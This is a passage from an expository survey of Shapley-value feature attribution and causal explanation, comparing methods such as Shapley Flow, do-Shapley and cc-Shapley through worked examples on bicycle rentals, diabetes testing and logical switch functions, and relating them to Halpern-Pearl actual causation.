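All these methods combine a feature's direct and indirect effects into a single number. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2021) argues that this causes problems. Asymmetric values can give a root cause credit that also belongs to the features it works through, and causal values reduce a feature's credit merely because the analyst has added one of its effects to the graph. Shapley Flow therefore assigns credit to the graph's arrows instead of its features.

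The method treats every arrow as a channel that carries a value from a cause to an effect. At first, all features have the values of a reference input. The method then opens the channels one at a time, following paths from the root causes to the prediction. When a new value reaches a feature, the method recalculates that feature's value. An arrow's credit is the average change in the prediction from opening it.

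For the bicycle example, we need to say where the rest of the temperature comes from. Suppose that temperature = 0.5·season + weather, where "weather" covers everything except the season, and that the reference value of each is 0. On the day in question, the season contributes 2 to the temperature and the weather contributes 1. The arrows then receive:

| Arrow | Credit |
|---|---|
| Season to prediction | 0 |
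| Season to temperature | 4 |
| Weather to temperature | 2 |
| Temperature to prediction | 6 |

This table contains both earlier answers. The arrows entering the model carry 0 from the season and 6 from the temperature, which are the marginal values. The arrows leaving the root causes carry 4 from the season and 2 from the weather, which match the asymmetric values. Wang and colleagues call each such cut through the graph an explanation boundary and treat everything beyond it as "the model". They require the credits across every boundary to add up to the same total, here 6, and an arrow that lies on two boundaries to have the same credit on both. Shapley Flow is the only method that meets these two requirements as well as versions of linearity and the null-player axiom for arrows.

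However, the features' totals no longer add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference. If we credit each feature with the arrows that leave it, the season gets 4 and the temperature gets 6. That makes 10, but the prediction is only 6 above the reference. The season's 4 units pass through the temperature, so they are counted twice.

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on linear models, for which they could calculate each feature's true direct effect and its true effect through all routes, which they call its indirect effect. They used a synthetic data set and a nutrition survey of 9,932 people. The table gives the average absolute errors over 1,000 test cases.

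| Method | Direct, nutrition | Direct, synthetic | Indirect, nutrition | Indirect, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley values | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Shapley Flow | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The zero errors are less impressive than they look, partly because Shapley Flow returns enough numbers to match both targets, which a method that returns one number per feature cannot do when the targets differ. The direct-effect target is again the coefficient times the distance from the reference, which baseline values match by algebra. For the nutrition data, the researchers drew the causal graph themselves and call it an oversimplification, so the errors measure agreement with that graph rather than with human biology. They did not include causal Shapley values in the comparison.

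The nutrition survey model predicts mortality, which rises with age. For one person, the baseline and asymmetric values for age are 0.10 and 0.16, but the conditional value is −0.26, as if age protected them. This person's magnesium level suggests someone even older, so when magnesium is added first, adding their true age lowers the expected risk. Magnesium doesn't make anyone older, so the inference from magnesium to age belongs in neither a causal explanation nor an explanation of the program.

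Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, also try to use causal arrows while keeping the total correct. Their method, DAG-SHAP, adds the arrows in any order that puts those into a feature before those out of it, then credits each feature with the arrows that leave it. They object that asymmetric values always add a cause before its effect, so the cause never gets credit for their interaction. In DAG-SHAP, a cause's own arrow to the prediction can be added after the effect's arrow, so the cause can share that credit.

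This reduces the XOR problem but doesn't remove it. With a zero-strength arrow from X1 to X2, the arrows have three possible orders. X2's arrow to the prediction completes the pair in two of them, and X1's arrow to the prediction does so in one. The values are therefore (1/6, 1/3), closer to (1/4, 1/4) than the asymmetric (0, 1/2) but still different, although the added link has no effect. Sun and colleagues also criticise Shapley Flow for ignoring what an intermediate feature contributes independently of its causes. Wang and colleagues had dealt with this by giving every feature a separate noise source, like "weather" in the example.

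### Two days at 13 °C

Heskes and colleagues argue that an explanation of a prediction should include the season's effect on the temperature by appealing to norm theory, a psychological account by Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller. According to this theory, people explain an event by comparing it with a more normal alternative, and what they consider normal depends on the context.

Their illustration uses bicycle rental data from Washington, D.C., and a model made of many decision trees. On two days in 2012, one in October and one in December, the temperature was about 13 °C, which is cool for October and warm for December. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for the October day and 6,241 for the December day. Marginal values explained both predictions in nearly the same way, mostly by temperature. Asymmetric values heavily emphasized the season. Causal values credited both temperature and season,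 and their explanations for the two days differed.

The simple model f = 2·x2 shows the same pattern. The temperature is 1 on both days, so the model predicts 2 each time. The autumn day has a season value of 4 and a seasonal average temperature of 2, while the winter day has values of −4 and −2.

| Day | Marginal | Causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | (4, −2) |
| Winter | (0, 2) | (−2, 4) | (−4, 6) |

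Heskes and colleagues find the marginal explanation too simple because it leaves out that one day is cold for its season and the other warm. But on both days this model reads a 1 and doubles it, so an explanation of what the program did should be the same for both. The fact that people judge a temperature by the time of year can't show that the program does.

Norm theory does support a narrower point, that an explanation should make a comparison its reader finds natural. We can do this by choosing a suitable reference, without giving the season any credit. If we compare the autumn day with a typical autumn day, (4, 2), the baseline Shapley values are (0, −2). If we compare the winter day with a typical winter day, (−4, −2), they are (0, 6). These explanations show that the first day is cool for its season and the second warm, and they still satisfy Dummy. But they answer a slightly different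 question, because they divide the gap from a typical day of that season instead of a typical day of the year.

Psychological evidence doesn't settle which causal method to use either. Heskes and colleagues cite the idea, going back to the philosopher David Lewis, that people imagine several possible scenarios when they judge causes, which fits the symmetric average over orders. They also cite evidence that people who consider a sequence of events in time tend to blame the first cause, which fits the asymmetric version. They say the choice depends on the context and call for user studies of whether their explanations meet practitioners' needs.

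Such studies could show which explanations people prefer or, more usefully, which ones help them predict what will happen. A person may find an explanation that mentions the season more natural and then wrongly expect the output to change when they edit the season field. Another may see a zero attribution for the season and wrongly conclude that rentals don't depend on it.

### Indirect effects and the Dummy axiom

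In the chain, the season's causal Shapley value of 2 violates Dummy but not the null-player axiom. Heskes and colleagues describe that axiom as giving zero to a feature that never contributes to the prediction, "directly nor indirectly". The season contributes indirectly, because setting it raises v from 0 to 4.

Causal values violate the Dummy axiom less often than conditional values do, because an unused feature gets credit only if it affects a feature the model uses. An unused feature gets no credit in the fork or under a common cause.

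Supporters of causal attributions generally accept this consequence. In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) extend integrated gradients to follow a causal graph. They name Dummy as the one axiom that fails, and say the method isn't meant for debugging a model's idiosyncrasies. Sun and colleagues instead reword the axiom so that a feature must get zero if it has no influence of its own on the outcome. The axiom keeps its name but no longer concerns which features the model uses.

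Defenders of these attributions argue that an indirect effect is a real effect. If the season had been different, the air would have been colder, the program would have received a lower temperature, and it would have predicted fewer rentals. Changing a feature that merely correlates with the temperature, by contrast, would not have changed the prediction. Giving the season an attribution of zero therefore leaves out that the prediction depends on it.

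Michiels and colleagues show why a researcher might want attributions that follow causal links. They simulated gene activity in developing cells, where a set of regulator genes drives the others, and trained a model to predict how far each cell had developed. Standard attribution methods tended to favour the regulated genes, while the causal version ranked the regulators higher. It had an advantage because it was given the true regulatory network, which the standard methods did not use. But a biologist who wants to change the cells' development needs to find the regulators, whether or not the model uses their activity directly.

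The defence succeeds in showing that the season matters to the prediction. It doesn't show that the season matters to f. The season's influence runs through the atmosphere and reaches the program only as a temperature, so a method that credits it is explaining a larger system. We can write that system down. Replacing the temperature by 0.5·season + weather turns the bicycle model into

g(season, weather) = season + 2·weather.

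The input is now (4, 1), and the marginal Shapley values of g are (4, 2), the same as the asymmetric values in the chain. The season is not a dummy in g, so giving it credit does not violate Dummy. The disagreement over Dummy is partly about which steps count as part of the model, as it was for the health program that calculates a body mass index. However, anyone can inspect the code that calculates the index, whereas the step from season to temperature is a claim about the world. An error in that claim changes the attribution even if the program stays the same.

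Reporting direct and indirect effects separately removes much of the danger. The direct part compares outputs of f with and without feature i's value, while the other features keep the same distribution. If f ignores the feature, that difference is zero, so the direct parts satisfy Dummy even when the totals don't. Suppose a lender's model doesn't use age but does use income, which depends on age. An auditor who sees a direct effect of zero and an indirect effect through income can conclude that the model doesn't use age itself, and can still ask whether it is acceptable for age to affect the decision through income.

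## Explaining the prediction or explaining the outcome

All the attributions discussed so far divide a model's output, f(x). But people usually consult a model because they care about the outcome it predicts, Y, such as whether a patient is ill or a borrower will repay a loan. An explanation of f(x) can be a poor guide to Y, because a model's inputs always cause its output, whereas the real-world features those inputs represent may be causes of the outcome, effects of it, or neither.

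*Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) gives the example of a teacher who uses students' grades to estimate how many hours they studied. Giving a student a few extra points raises the estimate but doesn't change how long the student studied. The grade therefore explains the estimate but not the studying. An input can be important because the model responds strongly to it, because it makes the predictions more accurate, or because changing the real feature would change the outcome. Zhao and Hastie point out that only the last kind of importance tells a scientist how the world works.

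### Replacing the prediction with the outcome

The most direct way to explain the outcome is to put Y where the model's output used to be. Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, define do-Shapley values as the Shapley values of

v(S) = E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ].

This is the value function of causal Shapley values with Y in place of f(X). The do-operator again means setting the real features. The Shapley values add up to E[Y | do(x)] − E[Y], the change in the expected outcome from setting all the features.

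In the bicycle example, suppose actual rentals depend on the season as well as the temperature, with Y = x1 + 2·x2 + noise, but a badly trained model still computes 2·x2. For the day (4, 3), the causal Shapley values of the prediction are still (2, 4), but the do-Shapley values are (6, 4). The season's extra 4 units come from its direct effect on rentals, which the model omits.

Jung and colleagues consider cases like a video streaming service that wants to know how sales calls, discounts and reported bugs affect whether customers stay. The company can run a model on any record, but it can't observe how the same customers would have behaved with different discounts, so it has to estimate v from past data and a causal graph.

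They replace Dummy with causal irrelevance, which gives a feature zero if setting it never changes the distribution of the outcome, whichever other features are already set. Under their other axioms, the contributions add up, features with the same causal power get equal shares, and the shares of any group of features approximate the effect of setting that group. They prove that only do-Shapley values satisfy all four. Because these axioms concern the outcome, a feature can get credit even if the model ignores it, or zero even if the model relies on it.

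### A glucose test after breakfast

Jung and colleagues assume that the outcome comes after all the features in the causal order. In medicine the outcome often comes first, as with the program that predicts flu from a fever.

Martin and Haufe, in *cc-Shapley*, construct an example of this kind. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose, G, to find out whether the patient has diabetes (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0), but the patient has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. If C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, then

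G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + noise.

Diabetes affects 15% of patients. Carbohydrate intake averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast, diabetes and noise are independent of one another.

An ideal model subtracts the breakfast's contribution from the glucose reading. What remains, G − 0.4·C, averages 85 in patients without diabetes and 125 in patients with it. The probability of diabetes is

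f(G, C) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 0.4·(G − 0.4·C − 105) − 1.73.

Here 105 is the midpoint between 85 and 125, and 1.73 is the logarithm of 0.85/0.15, which accounts for the disease being uncommon. For a reading of 140, the probability of disease is 93.5% if the patient ate 60 units of carbohydrate and 2.3% if the patient ate 100. It is lower in the second case because the larger breakfast explains most of the extra glucose.

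For the patient with G = 140 and C = 100, the probability depends on what the doctor knows:

| Features known | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| Breakfast only | 15% |
| Glucose only | 61.4% |
| Both | 2.3% |

The two-player formula then gives

φG = ½(0.614 − 0.15) + ½(0.023 − 0.15) = 0.17 and φC = ½(0.15 − 0.15) + ½(0.023 − 0.614) = −0.30.

These are conditional Shapley values, and they are the same whether we explain the prediction or the outcome. In any group of patients, an ideal model's average prediction equals the actual rate of diabetes, so replacing f(X) with Y makes no difference as long as we only observe the features.

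### Suppressors and collider bias

Eating a large breakfast and having diabetes are independent among all patients, but not among patients with the same glucose reading. A large breakfast can explain a reading of 140 without diabetes, so among patients with that reading, those who ate one are less likely to have diabetes. The value of −0.30 reflects this association, not a protective effect of breakfast. Glucose is a collider, a variable that two others both affect. When we compare only cases with the same value of a collider, its causes become associated, which is called collider bias.

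Breakfast is also a suppressor variable. It is unrelated to the outcome but helps the prediction by removing noise from the glucose reading. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that suppressors are widespread. For example, a disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure changes with age, a good model will still use age to judge whether a reading is high.

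A suppressor can have a larger weight, in magnitude, than the feature it corrects. In an example from Haufe and colleagues, X1 is the outcome plus noise, and X2 is only noise, correlated with the noise in X1. In the best linear model, the weight of X2 is −c·s1/s2 times that of X1, where c is the correlation between the two noises and s1 and s2 are their standard deviations. If c is 0.8 and s1 is twice s2, the weight of X2 is −1.6 times that of X1, although X2 alone cannot be used to predict the outcome.

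Haufe and colleagues object to methods that mark such features as important. They demand the statistical association property, which allows a feature a non-zero attribution only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already defined importance this way and found that many popular methods performed poorly on simulated data with suppressors. Marginal Shapley values, conditional Shapley values and integrated gradients all lack the property.

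They are concerned about how people use attributions. A doctor who sees that a model relies on an apparently irrelevant feature may reject a good model, and a researcher may mistake a suppressor for a new risk factor. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) adds that attribution methods don't distinguish suppressors from confounders, which affect both the outcome and another feature. The usual check is to delete a feature and see whether the predictions get worse. This would not reveal the mistake, because deleting a suppressor does make them worse.

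One way to avoid crediting suppressors is to judge each feature on its own, by E[Y | xi] − E[Y]. Breakfast then gets 0 and a glucose reading of 140 gets 0.46. But this method misses features that matter only in combination. Let X1 and X2 be independent, each −1 or +1 with equal probability, and let Y = X1·X2. The expected outcome is still 0 when only one feature is known, but the two together determine Y exactly. Martin and Haufe give this example with the values 0 and 1, but it fails with those values because learning that X1 is 1 raises the expected product from 1/4 to 1/2.

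Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, make the same point with the XOR function. They distinguish two questions a doctor may ask about a biological marker: whether it is associated with the disease, and whether measuring it improves a prediction that already uses the other measurements. They argue that no single importance score can answer both. For example, eating breakfast is not associated with diabetes, but a doctor who has a patient's glucose reading should ask about breakfast because the answer helps to interpret the reading.

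The product example is also awkward for the statistical association property. Neither X1 nor X2 is associated with Y, so the property, taken literally, requires attributions of zero for both, even though they are the only causes of Y.

### Observing one feature and setting the others

Martin and Haufe want to consider features in combination without introducing collider bias. Their solution is to observe the feature under study and to set the others, which they call its context, by intervention. The resulting cc-Shapley values, short for "causal context", use the usual Shapley weights to average the difference

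E[ Y | xi, do(x_S) ] − E[ Y | do(x_S) ]

over every set S that leaves i out. Because we observe feature i, it can count as evidence about its causes, so a symptom can get credit for revealing a disease. Because we set the other features, they can't act as evidence about theirs.

To evaluate breakfast in the context of glucose, we imagine artificially setting the patient's glucose to 140. Neither the reading nor the breakfast is then evidence about diabetes, so the probability stays at 15% whether or not we know what the patient ate, and breakfast gets zero. To evaluate glucose in the context of breakfast, we set the breakfast to 100 and observe the glucose. Nothing in the example influences what the patient eats, so setting the breakfast has the same consequences as observing it, and glucose keeps its 0.17.

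The other methods give this patient quite different numbers:

| Attribution | What it explains | Glucose | Breakfast | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Prediction | +0.26 | −0.39 | −0.13 |
| Conditional | Prediction or outcome | +0.17 | −0.30 | −0.13 |
| Causal | Prediction | +0.23 | −0.35 | −0.13 |
| Asymmetric, breakfast first | Prediction or outcome | −0.13 | 0 | −0.13 |
| do-Shapley | Outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 |
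| cc-Shapley | Outcome | +0.17 | 0 | +0.17 |

The do-Shapley values are zero because neither glucose nor breakfast causes diabetes in this example, so setting them leaves the risk at 15%. Zero is the right answer for someone who wants to prevent the disease, but it doesn't help with a diagnosis. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2024) proposes another measure for outcomes, which credits each variable with what it adds to the information from its own causes. Martin and Haufe show that this measure also gives both features zero.

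The cc-Shapley values violate efficiency because they don't add up to the difference between this patient's probability and the average. The probability of 2.3% is 12.7 percentage points below average, but the values add up to +17 points. This happens because the formula treats the feature under study differently from its context, so there is no single value function v(S) whose total could be divided among the features.

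A doctor who saw only +0.17 for glucose and zero for breakfast would think the patient was at increased risk, when diabetes is very unlikely. The +0.17 is the average of two opposite results, because the glucose reading is alarming on its own (+0.46) but reassuring after such a large breakfast (−0.13). Reporting both results would be more useful than averaging them. The asymmetric values give the second result and keep the correct total, but only because the analyst has chosen to add breakfast first.

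Martin and Haufe mostly use their values to show patterns across many patients, and the method looks better for this purpose. In a second simulated example, a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, and both affect two measures of blood sugar. Conditional values gave a high body mass index negative relevance, as if it protected people from diabetes. The cc-Shapley values gave it positive relevance.

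Their real data are measurements of proteins in cells, for which biologists had already proposed a causal graph. They predicted the level of one protein, PKA, from seven others. When the protein PKC is the only feature considered, a high level of it goes with a slightly higher level of PKA. Conditional values gave PKC mixed or negative relevance, while cc-Shapley values kept the slight positive relevance. PKC is connected to PKA through several colliders, so collider bias could explain the difference. But nobody knows the correct attributions for these proteins, and agreement with the one-feature analysis is weak support because the same researchers showed that such an analysis can miss what matters. They also calculated the values on 10,000 samples from a model fitted to the graph, not on the original measurements, so an error in the graph would affect the result.

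The proof of the statistical association property covers features that have no open path to the outcome in the causal graph. These are usually the features with no statistical association with the outcome, but not when Y = X1·X2. In that case, cc-Shapley values assign half of the product to each feature, which violates the property but is the more sensible answer.

### What an auditor needs to see

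A defender of marginal values can reply that the model does use the breakfast data. If a nurse types 60 instead of 100 into the carbohydrate field, the predicted probability for a glucose reading of 140 rises from 2.3% to 93.5%. An auditor needs to know this, and the cc-Shapley value of zero does not show it.

Haufe and colleagues accept part of this reply. They agree that a developer may want a list of all the features a model uses, for example to remove the unused ones, and they think no single explanation can serve developers, physicians and regulators alike. But they argue that "using a feature" is ambiguous.

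The glucose example shows why. If the patient had eaten 60 units of carbohydrate instead of 100, the glucose reading would have been 124 instead of 140. The corrected reading, G − 0.4·C, would still be 100, and the prediction would still be 2.3%. Eating a different breakfast therefore wouldn't change the prediction, although editing the carbohydrate field alone would. Causal Shapley values nevertheless give breakfast −0.35, because in one of the two orders they set glucose to 140 first, after which breakfast can't affect it.

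The same ambiguity arises with protected attributes. Haufe and colleagues point out that a hiring model may put a non-zero weight on such an attribute to remove its influence from another feature. For example, if a test understates one group's ability by 10 points, a model can correct this by adding 10 points to that group's scores. Marginal values would show an auditor that the model uses group membership, whereas an attribution of zero would give the auditor no reason to investigate. The auditor would still have to know how the test works to decide whether the model is correcting the test or discriminating.

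### When a model's responses reveal effects in the world

Under some conditions, changing a model's inputs does show what would happen to the outcome if someone changed the real features. Zhao and Hastie noticed that a popular way of visualising models, the partial dependence plot, has the same formula as Pearl's back-door adjustment, a method for estimating causal effects from observational data. The plot shows

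E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

for different values of x_S. This is also the marginal value function. If the model's prediction is the expected outcome given the features, the formula equals E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] when the remaining features satisfy the back-door criterion:

- The features in S affect none of the remaining features.
- The remaining features block every back-door path, meaning every route between S and the outcome that begins with an arrow into S. Such a route usually passes through a common cause.

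In the bicycle example, the plot for temperature satisfies the criterion if the season is the only common cause of temperature and rentals. The plot for the season doesn't satisfy it, because the season affects the temperature. For the model f = 2·x2, the season's plot is misleadingly flat.

The glucose model violates the criterion because an arrow runs directly from diabetes to glucose, and no other feature can block that path. Setting the glucose input to 140 for all patients raises the model's average output from 15% to 73%, but raising their actual glucose would leave the rate of diabetes at 15%.

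A Shapley value combines many sets S, so it can be reliably interpreted as causal only if the criterion holds for all of them. This requires that no feature affects another, that the outcome affects no feature, and that no unrecorded factor affects both a feature and the outcome. If the model is also accurate, its marginal Shapley values equal the do-Shapley values of the outcome. In most real data sets, at least one of these conditions is doubtful.

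Zhao and Hastie apply the criterion to air pollution and house prices in 506 suburban areas of Boston. They assume that pollution affects none of the other recorded features, such as crime and the number of rooms, and that these features block all the back-door paths. In the plots for three models, prices hardly change with pollution until it reaches a high level, and then they drop. Zhao and Hastie acknowledge that the drop could be a causal effect or could reflect a common cause missing from the data.

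It takes less knowledge to find out whether a feature is a direct cause of the outcome than to measure the size of its effect. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, switch a yes-or-no input from 0 to 1, leave the other inputs as they are, and average the change in the prediction over the data. According to their theorem, the average is non-zero for direct causes and zero for all other features, if four assumptions hold:

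- The data include all the relevant variables.
- None of the features is an effect of the outcome.
- The model gives the true probability of the outcome for every input.
- The variables are independent only where the causal graph implies it, an assumption called faithfulness.

An analyst then needs to know which features come before the outcome, but not how the features affect one another. But a zero average is weaker evidence than the theorem suggests, because a feature that raises risk for half the population and lowers it equally for the other half can also have a zero average.

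If some causes are unrecorded, the test can also pick out suppressors. Suppose that smoking causes a disease, and the data do not record smoking but do record stained fingers, which can also come from working with paint. An accurate model will give stains less weight as evidence of smoking when someone works with paint, so changing the paint input will change the prediction, although paint has no effect on the disease. Cheng and colleagues remove features that are independent of the outcome, in effect using the statistical association property as a filter. This correctly removes paint work, but it would also remove X1 and X2 when Y = X1·X2, although both are causes. The method avoids this error only by assuming faithfulness, which rules out such cases.

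## Whether relevance should be limited to causal influence

Defenders of marginal Shapley values give the season no credit because the bicycle model doesn't take it as an input, while defenders of causal Shapley values give it credit because it warms the air. Both sides hold that a feature is relevant to a prediction only if it influenced that prediction. They disagree about whether the influence may pass through the outside world before it reaches the model.

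People who read attributions tend to take the principle as two claims:

1. A feature that did not influence the prediction should get no credit.
2. A feature that did influence the prediction should get some credit.

Strictly, the principle contains only the first claim. But without the second, a reader could not tell from a zero attribution whether the feature mattered. To test both claims, it helps to start with how the program's inputs affect its output, and to leave causation among the things those inputs describe for the harder cases of root causes and proxies.

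### A switch that ignores one of its inputs

The Dummy axiom gives only a weak form of the first claim, because it covers only features that make no difference at any input. It doesn't cover a feature that matters for some inputs but does nothing for the one we want to explain.

Suppose f returns x1 if x3 is 1, and x2 if x3 is 0. The input is (1, 1, 1) and the reference is (0, 0, 0), so the output rises from 0 to 1. At this input the program returns x1, and changing x2 alone to 0 leaves the output at 1. Baseline Shapley values move the features from 0 to 1 in each of the six possible orders and record how the output changes at each step:

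| Order | Change from x1 | Change from x2 | Change from x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x3, x2, x1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

x2 gets half of the credit because in three of the orders it changes while the switch x3 is still 0, when the program is still returning x2. Dummy permits this because x2 affects the output whenever x3 is 0. Averaging over many references reduces x2's credit but doesn't remove it. If the three inputs are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the marginal Shapley values are (3/8, 1/8, 0), so x2 still gets a quarter of the total.

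These numbers can be defended as explaining a difference between two inputs, since x2 controls the output at one of them. They are a fair answer to how the features together account for that difference, but they will mislead someone who asks what the output depended on in this case.

The obvious correction, crediting a feature only if changing it alone alters the output, would give no credit to either value in "1 OR 1", though together they determine the result. Shapley values credit both, but they can be the same for OR and AND. With the input (1, 1) and the reference (0, 0), the baseline Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2) for both functions. As the features change from 0 to 1 one at a time, the first change raises the output of OR and the second raises the output of AND, so averaging over both orders gives each feature 1/2. Yet changing just one feature back to 0 alters the output only for AND.

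A different formula for dividing the total would not distinguish AND from OR. The two features are interchangeable in both functions and the total is 1 each time, so any rule that satisfies symmetry and efficiency must give each feature one half. Readers therefore cannot tell from the shares alone whether both features were necessary or either would have been enough.

### What counts as an actual cause

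The OR problem is an old one in law and philosophy. The usual legal test asks whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's act, and it fails when two acts were each enough. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual causation, meaning what caused one particular event, that is meant to handle such cases. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, sets out three versions. In all of them, the cause and the effect must both have occurred, and the cause must contain nothing superfluous. The versions differ in how they test whether the effect depended on the cause:

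- Original version: changing the cause must remove the effect, and we may first give some other variables values they didn't actually have. With those new values in place, keeping the cause must preserve the effect, even if we return any of the remaining variables to their actual values.
- Updated version: keeping the cause must also preserve the effect when only some of the other variables take their new values.
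- Modified version: we may hold other variables at their actual values while we change the cause, but we may not give them new ones.

For AND, changing either feature alone changes the output from 1 to 0, so every version counts each feature as a cause. For OR, the original version lets us set x2 to 0, and the output then depends on x1, so x1 is a cause. The updated version also counts x1 as a cause, because keeping x1 at 1 keeps the output at 1 whether or not x2 changes. The same reasoning applies to x2. The modified version doesn't let us set x2 to 0. The output changes only if both features change, so the pair is a single cause and each feature is part of it.

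In the switch, changing x1 alone turns the output to 0, so x1 is a cause in every version. For x2, the older versions let us set x3 to 0, and the output then follows x2. Keeping x2 at 1 preserves the output for either value of x3, so x2 is a cause. The same reasoning, with x2 set to 0, makes x3 a cause. Under the modified version, neither x2 nor x3 is a cause by itself, but changing both gives f(1, 0, 0) = 0, so together they form a cause.

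| Feature | Does changing it alone alter the output? | Original and updated versions | Modified version | Baseline Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either input of AND | Yes | Cause | Cause | 1/2 |
| Either input of OR | No | Cause | Part of a cause | 1/2 |
| Switch, x1 | Yes | Cause | Cause | 1/2 |
| Switch, x2 | No | Cause | Part of a cause | 1/2 |
| Switch, x3 | No | Cause | Part of a cause | 0 |

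These verdicts are a problem for anyone who hoped to use actual causation to argue against giving x2 credit. They are also the same for x2 and x3, while the Shapley value gives one of them half the credit and the other none.

Halpern often deals with such cases by adding variables that describe the mechanism. Let r1 be 1 when the program passes on a 1 from x1, which requires both x3 = 1 and x1 = 1. Let r2 be 1 when it passes on a 1 from x2, which requires x3 = 0 and x2 = 1. The output is 1 if either r1 or r2 is 1. At (1, 1, 1), r1 is 1 and r2 is 0. If we hold r2 at 0 and change x3 to 0, the output becomes 0, so x3 is now a cause. Changing x2 has no effect, since r1 is still 1. Under the older versions, x2 is no longer a cause either. They allow us to set x3 to 0 so that the output follows x2, but the effect disappears when we return r2 to its actual value. The causes are now x1 and x3 under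 all three versions.

The first claim seems to require this result, but the result depends on more than f. Another program could compute the same function by first comparing x1 with x2, returning their shared value if they are equal, and reading x3 only if they differ. At (1, 1, 1) this second program never reads x3, and under the same analysis the causes are x1 and x2. Shapley values depend on f and the choice of v, so they are the same for both programs.

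*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, by Urbaniak and colleagues, gives an example in which the difference would matter. A bank checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else. It turns down Alice, a woman with bad credit. Neither being a man nor having good credit would alone have been enough to get her the loan. But she never failed a credit check, because the bank never ran one. If we hold fixed that she never failed a check and make her a man, she gets the loan, so her gender caused the refusal and her credit did not.

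With a man who has good credit as the baseline, Alice's Shapley values are −1/2 for gender and −1/2 for credit. They would be the same at a bank that checks everyone's credit first and then rejects the women who pass, although there her credit would be the cause of her rejection. Both banks approve exactly the same people, so the even split is reasonable for an auditor of the overall policy, but it doesn't explain why Alice's own application failed.

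For many models, though, no one can say which inputs the program used. A neural network might compute the switch as x1·x3 + x2·(1 − x3), which multiplies x2 by zero when x3 is 1. Whether x2 took part then depends on which intermediate results we treat as variables. In a similar case from Halpern, an engineer diverts a train to the right-hand track, and it arrives anyway because the two tracks rejoin. With one variable for the track the train takes, diverting it is not a cause of its arrival in any of the three versions of the definition. With separate variables for "on the left track" and "on the right track", it is a cause in all three. Halpern generally sees this sensitivity as an advantage, because the choice of variables expresses what we care about. He also writes that he knows of no convincing argument that one definition is the right one.

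Whether something counts as a cause can also depend on which alternatives are considered. In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant into a river and company B dumps 60, and 80 is enough to kill the fish. The older versions count B as a cause only if A could have dumped some intermediate amount, such as 50 kilograms. Baseline Shapley values behave similarly. If neither company dumps anything in the reference, A gets all the credit, but if A dumps 50 kilograms in the reference, each company gets half. So actual causation still requires choosing a comparison.

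Causal influence can conflict with the Dummy axiom. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, describes a hiring process with two reviewers, either of whom can reject a candidate. Billy rejects religious candidates and Cindy rejects the others. Nobody gets hired, so religion is a dummy feature in the function from candidates to decisions, and there is no difference from the average to divide among the features. Yet a religious candidate fails because of Billy. If we hold fixed that Cindy did not object and make the candidate non-religious, the candidate gets the job. Beckers concludes that religion caused the rejection and that the process is unfair. If we accept this, looking only at the function can hide an influence that the person affected would care about.

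The basic form of actual causation also gives only a yes or no answer. Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a graded version, the degree of responsibility. As Urbaniak and colleagues describe it, a feature gets 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other variables that we must change before the outcome depends on that feature. Each input of AND gets 1 and each input of OR gets 1/2, whereas Shapley values do not show this difference. But the scores add up to 2 for AND and 1 for OR, so they are no longer shares of the prediction.

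### Features that could not have changed the prediction

Researchers who apply formal logic to machine learning have criticized Shapley values using a criterion that needs no information about routes. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, call a set of features sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, meaning one that loses this guarantee if any feature is removed. According to *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025), the same features are relevant if we instead use minimal sets of features for which changing the values can alter the prediction.

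This criterion is close to actual causation. Beckers defines an actual cause in terms of sufficient sets and proves that, if no feature affects another, the features with some claim to be actual causes are exactly those in a minimal sufficient set. In the switch, the minimal sufficient sets are {x1, x3} and {x1, x2}, so all three features are relevant. By this standard, it is acceptable to give x2 credit but a mistake to give x3 zero.

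Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a small example in which both claims fail at once. The model has two binary features, independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1:

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |

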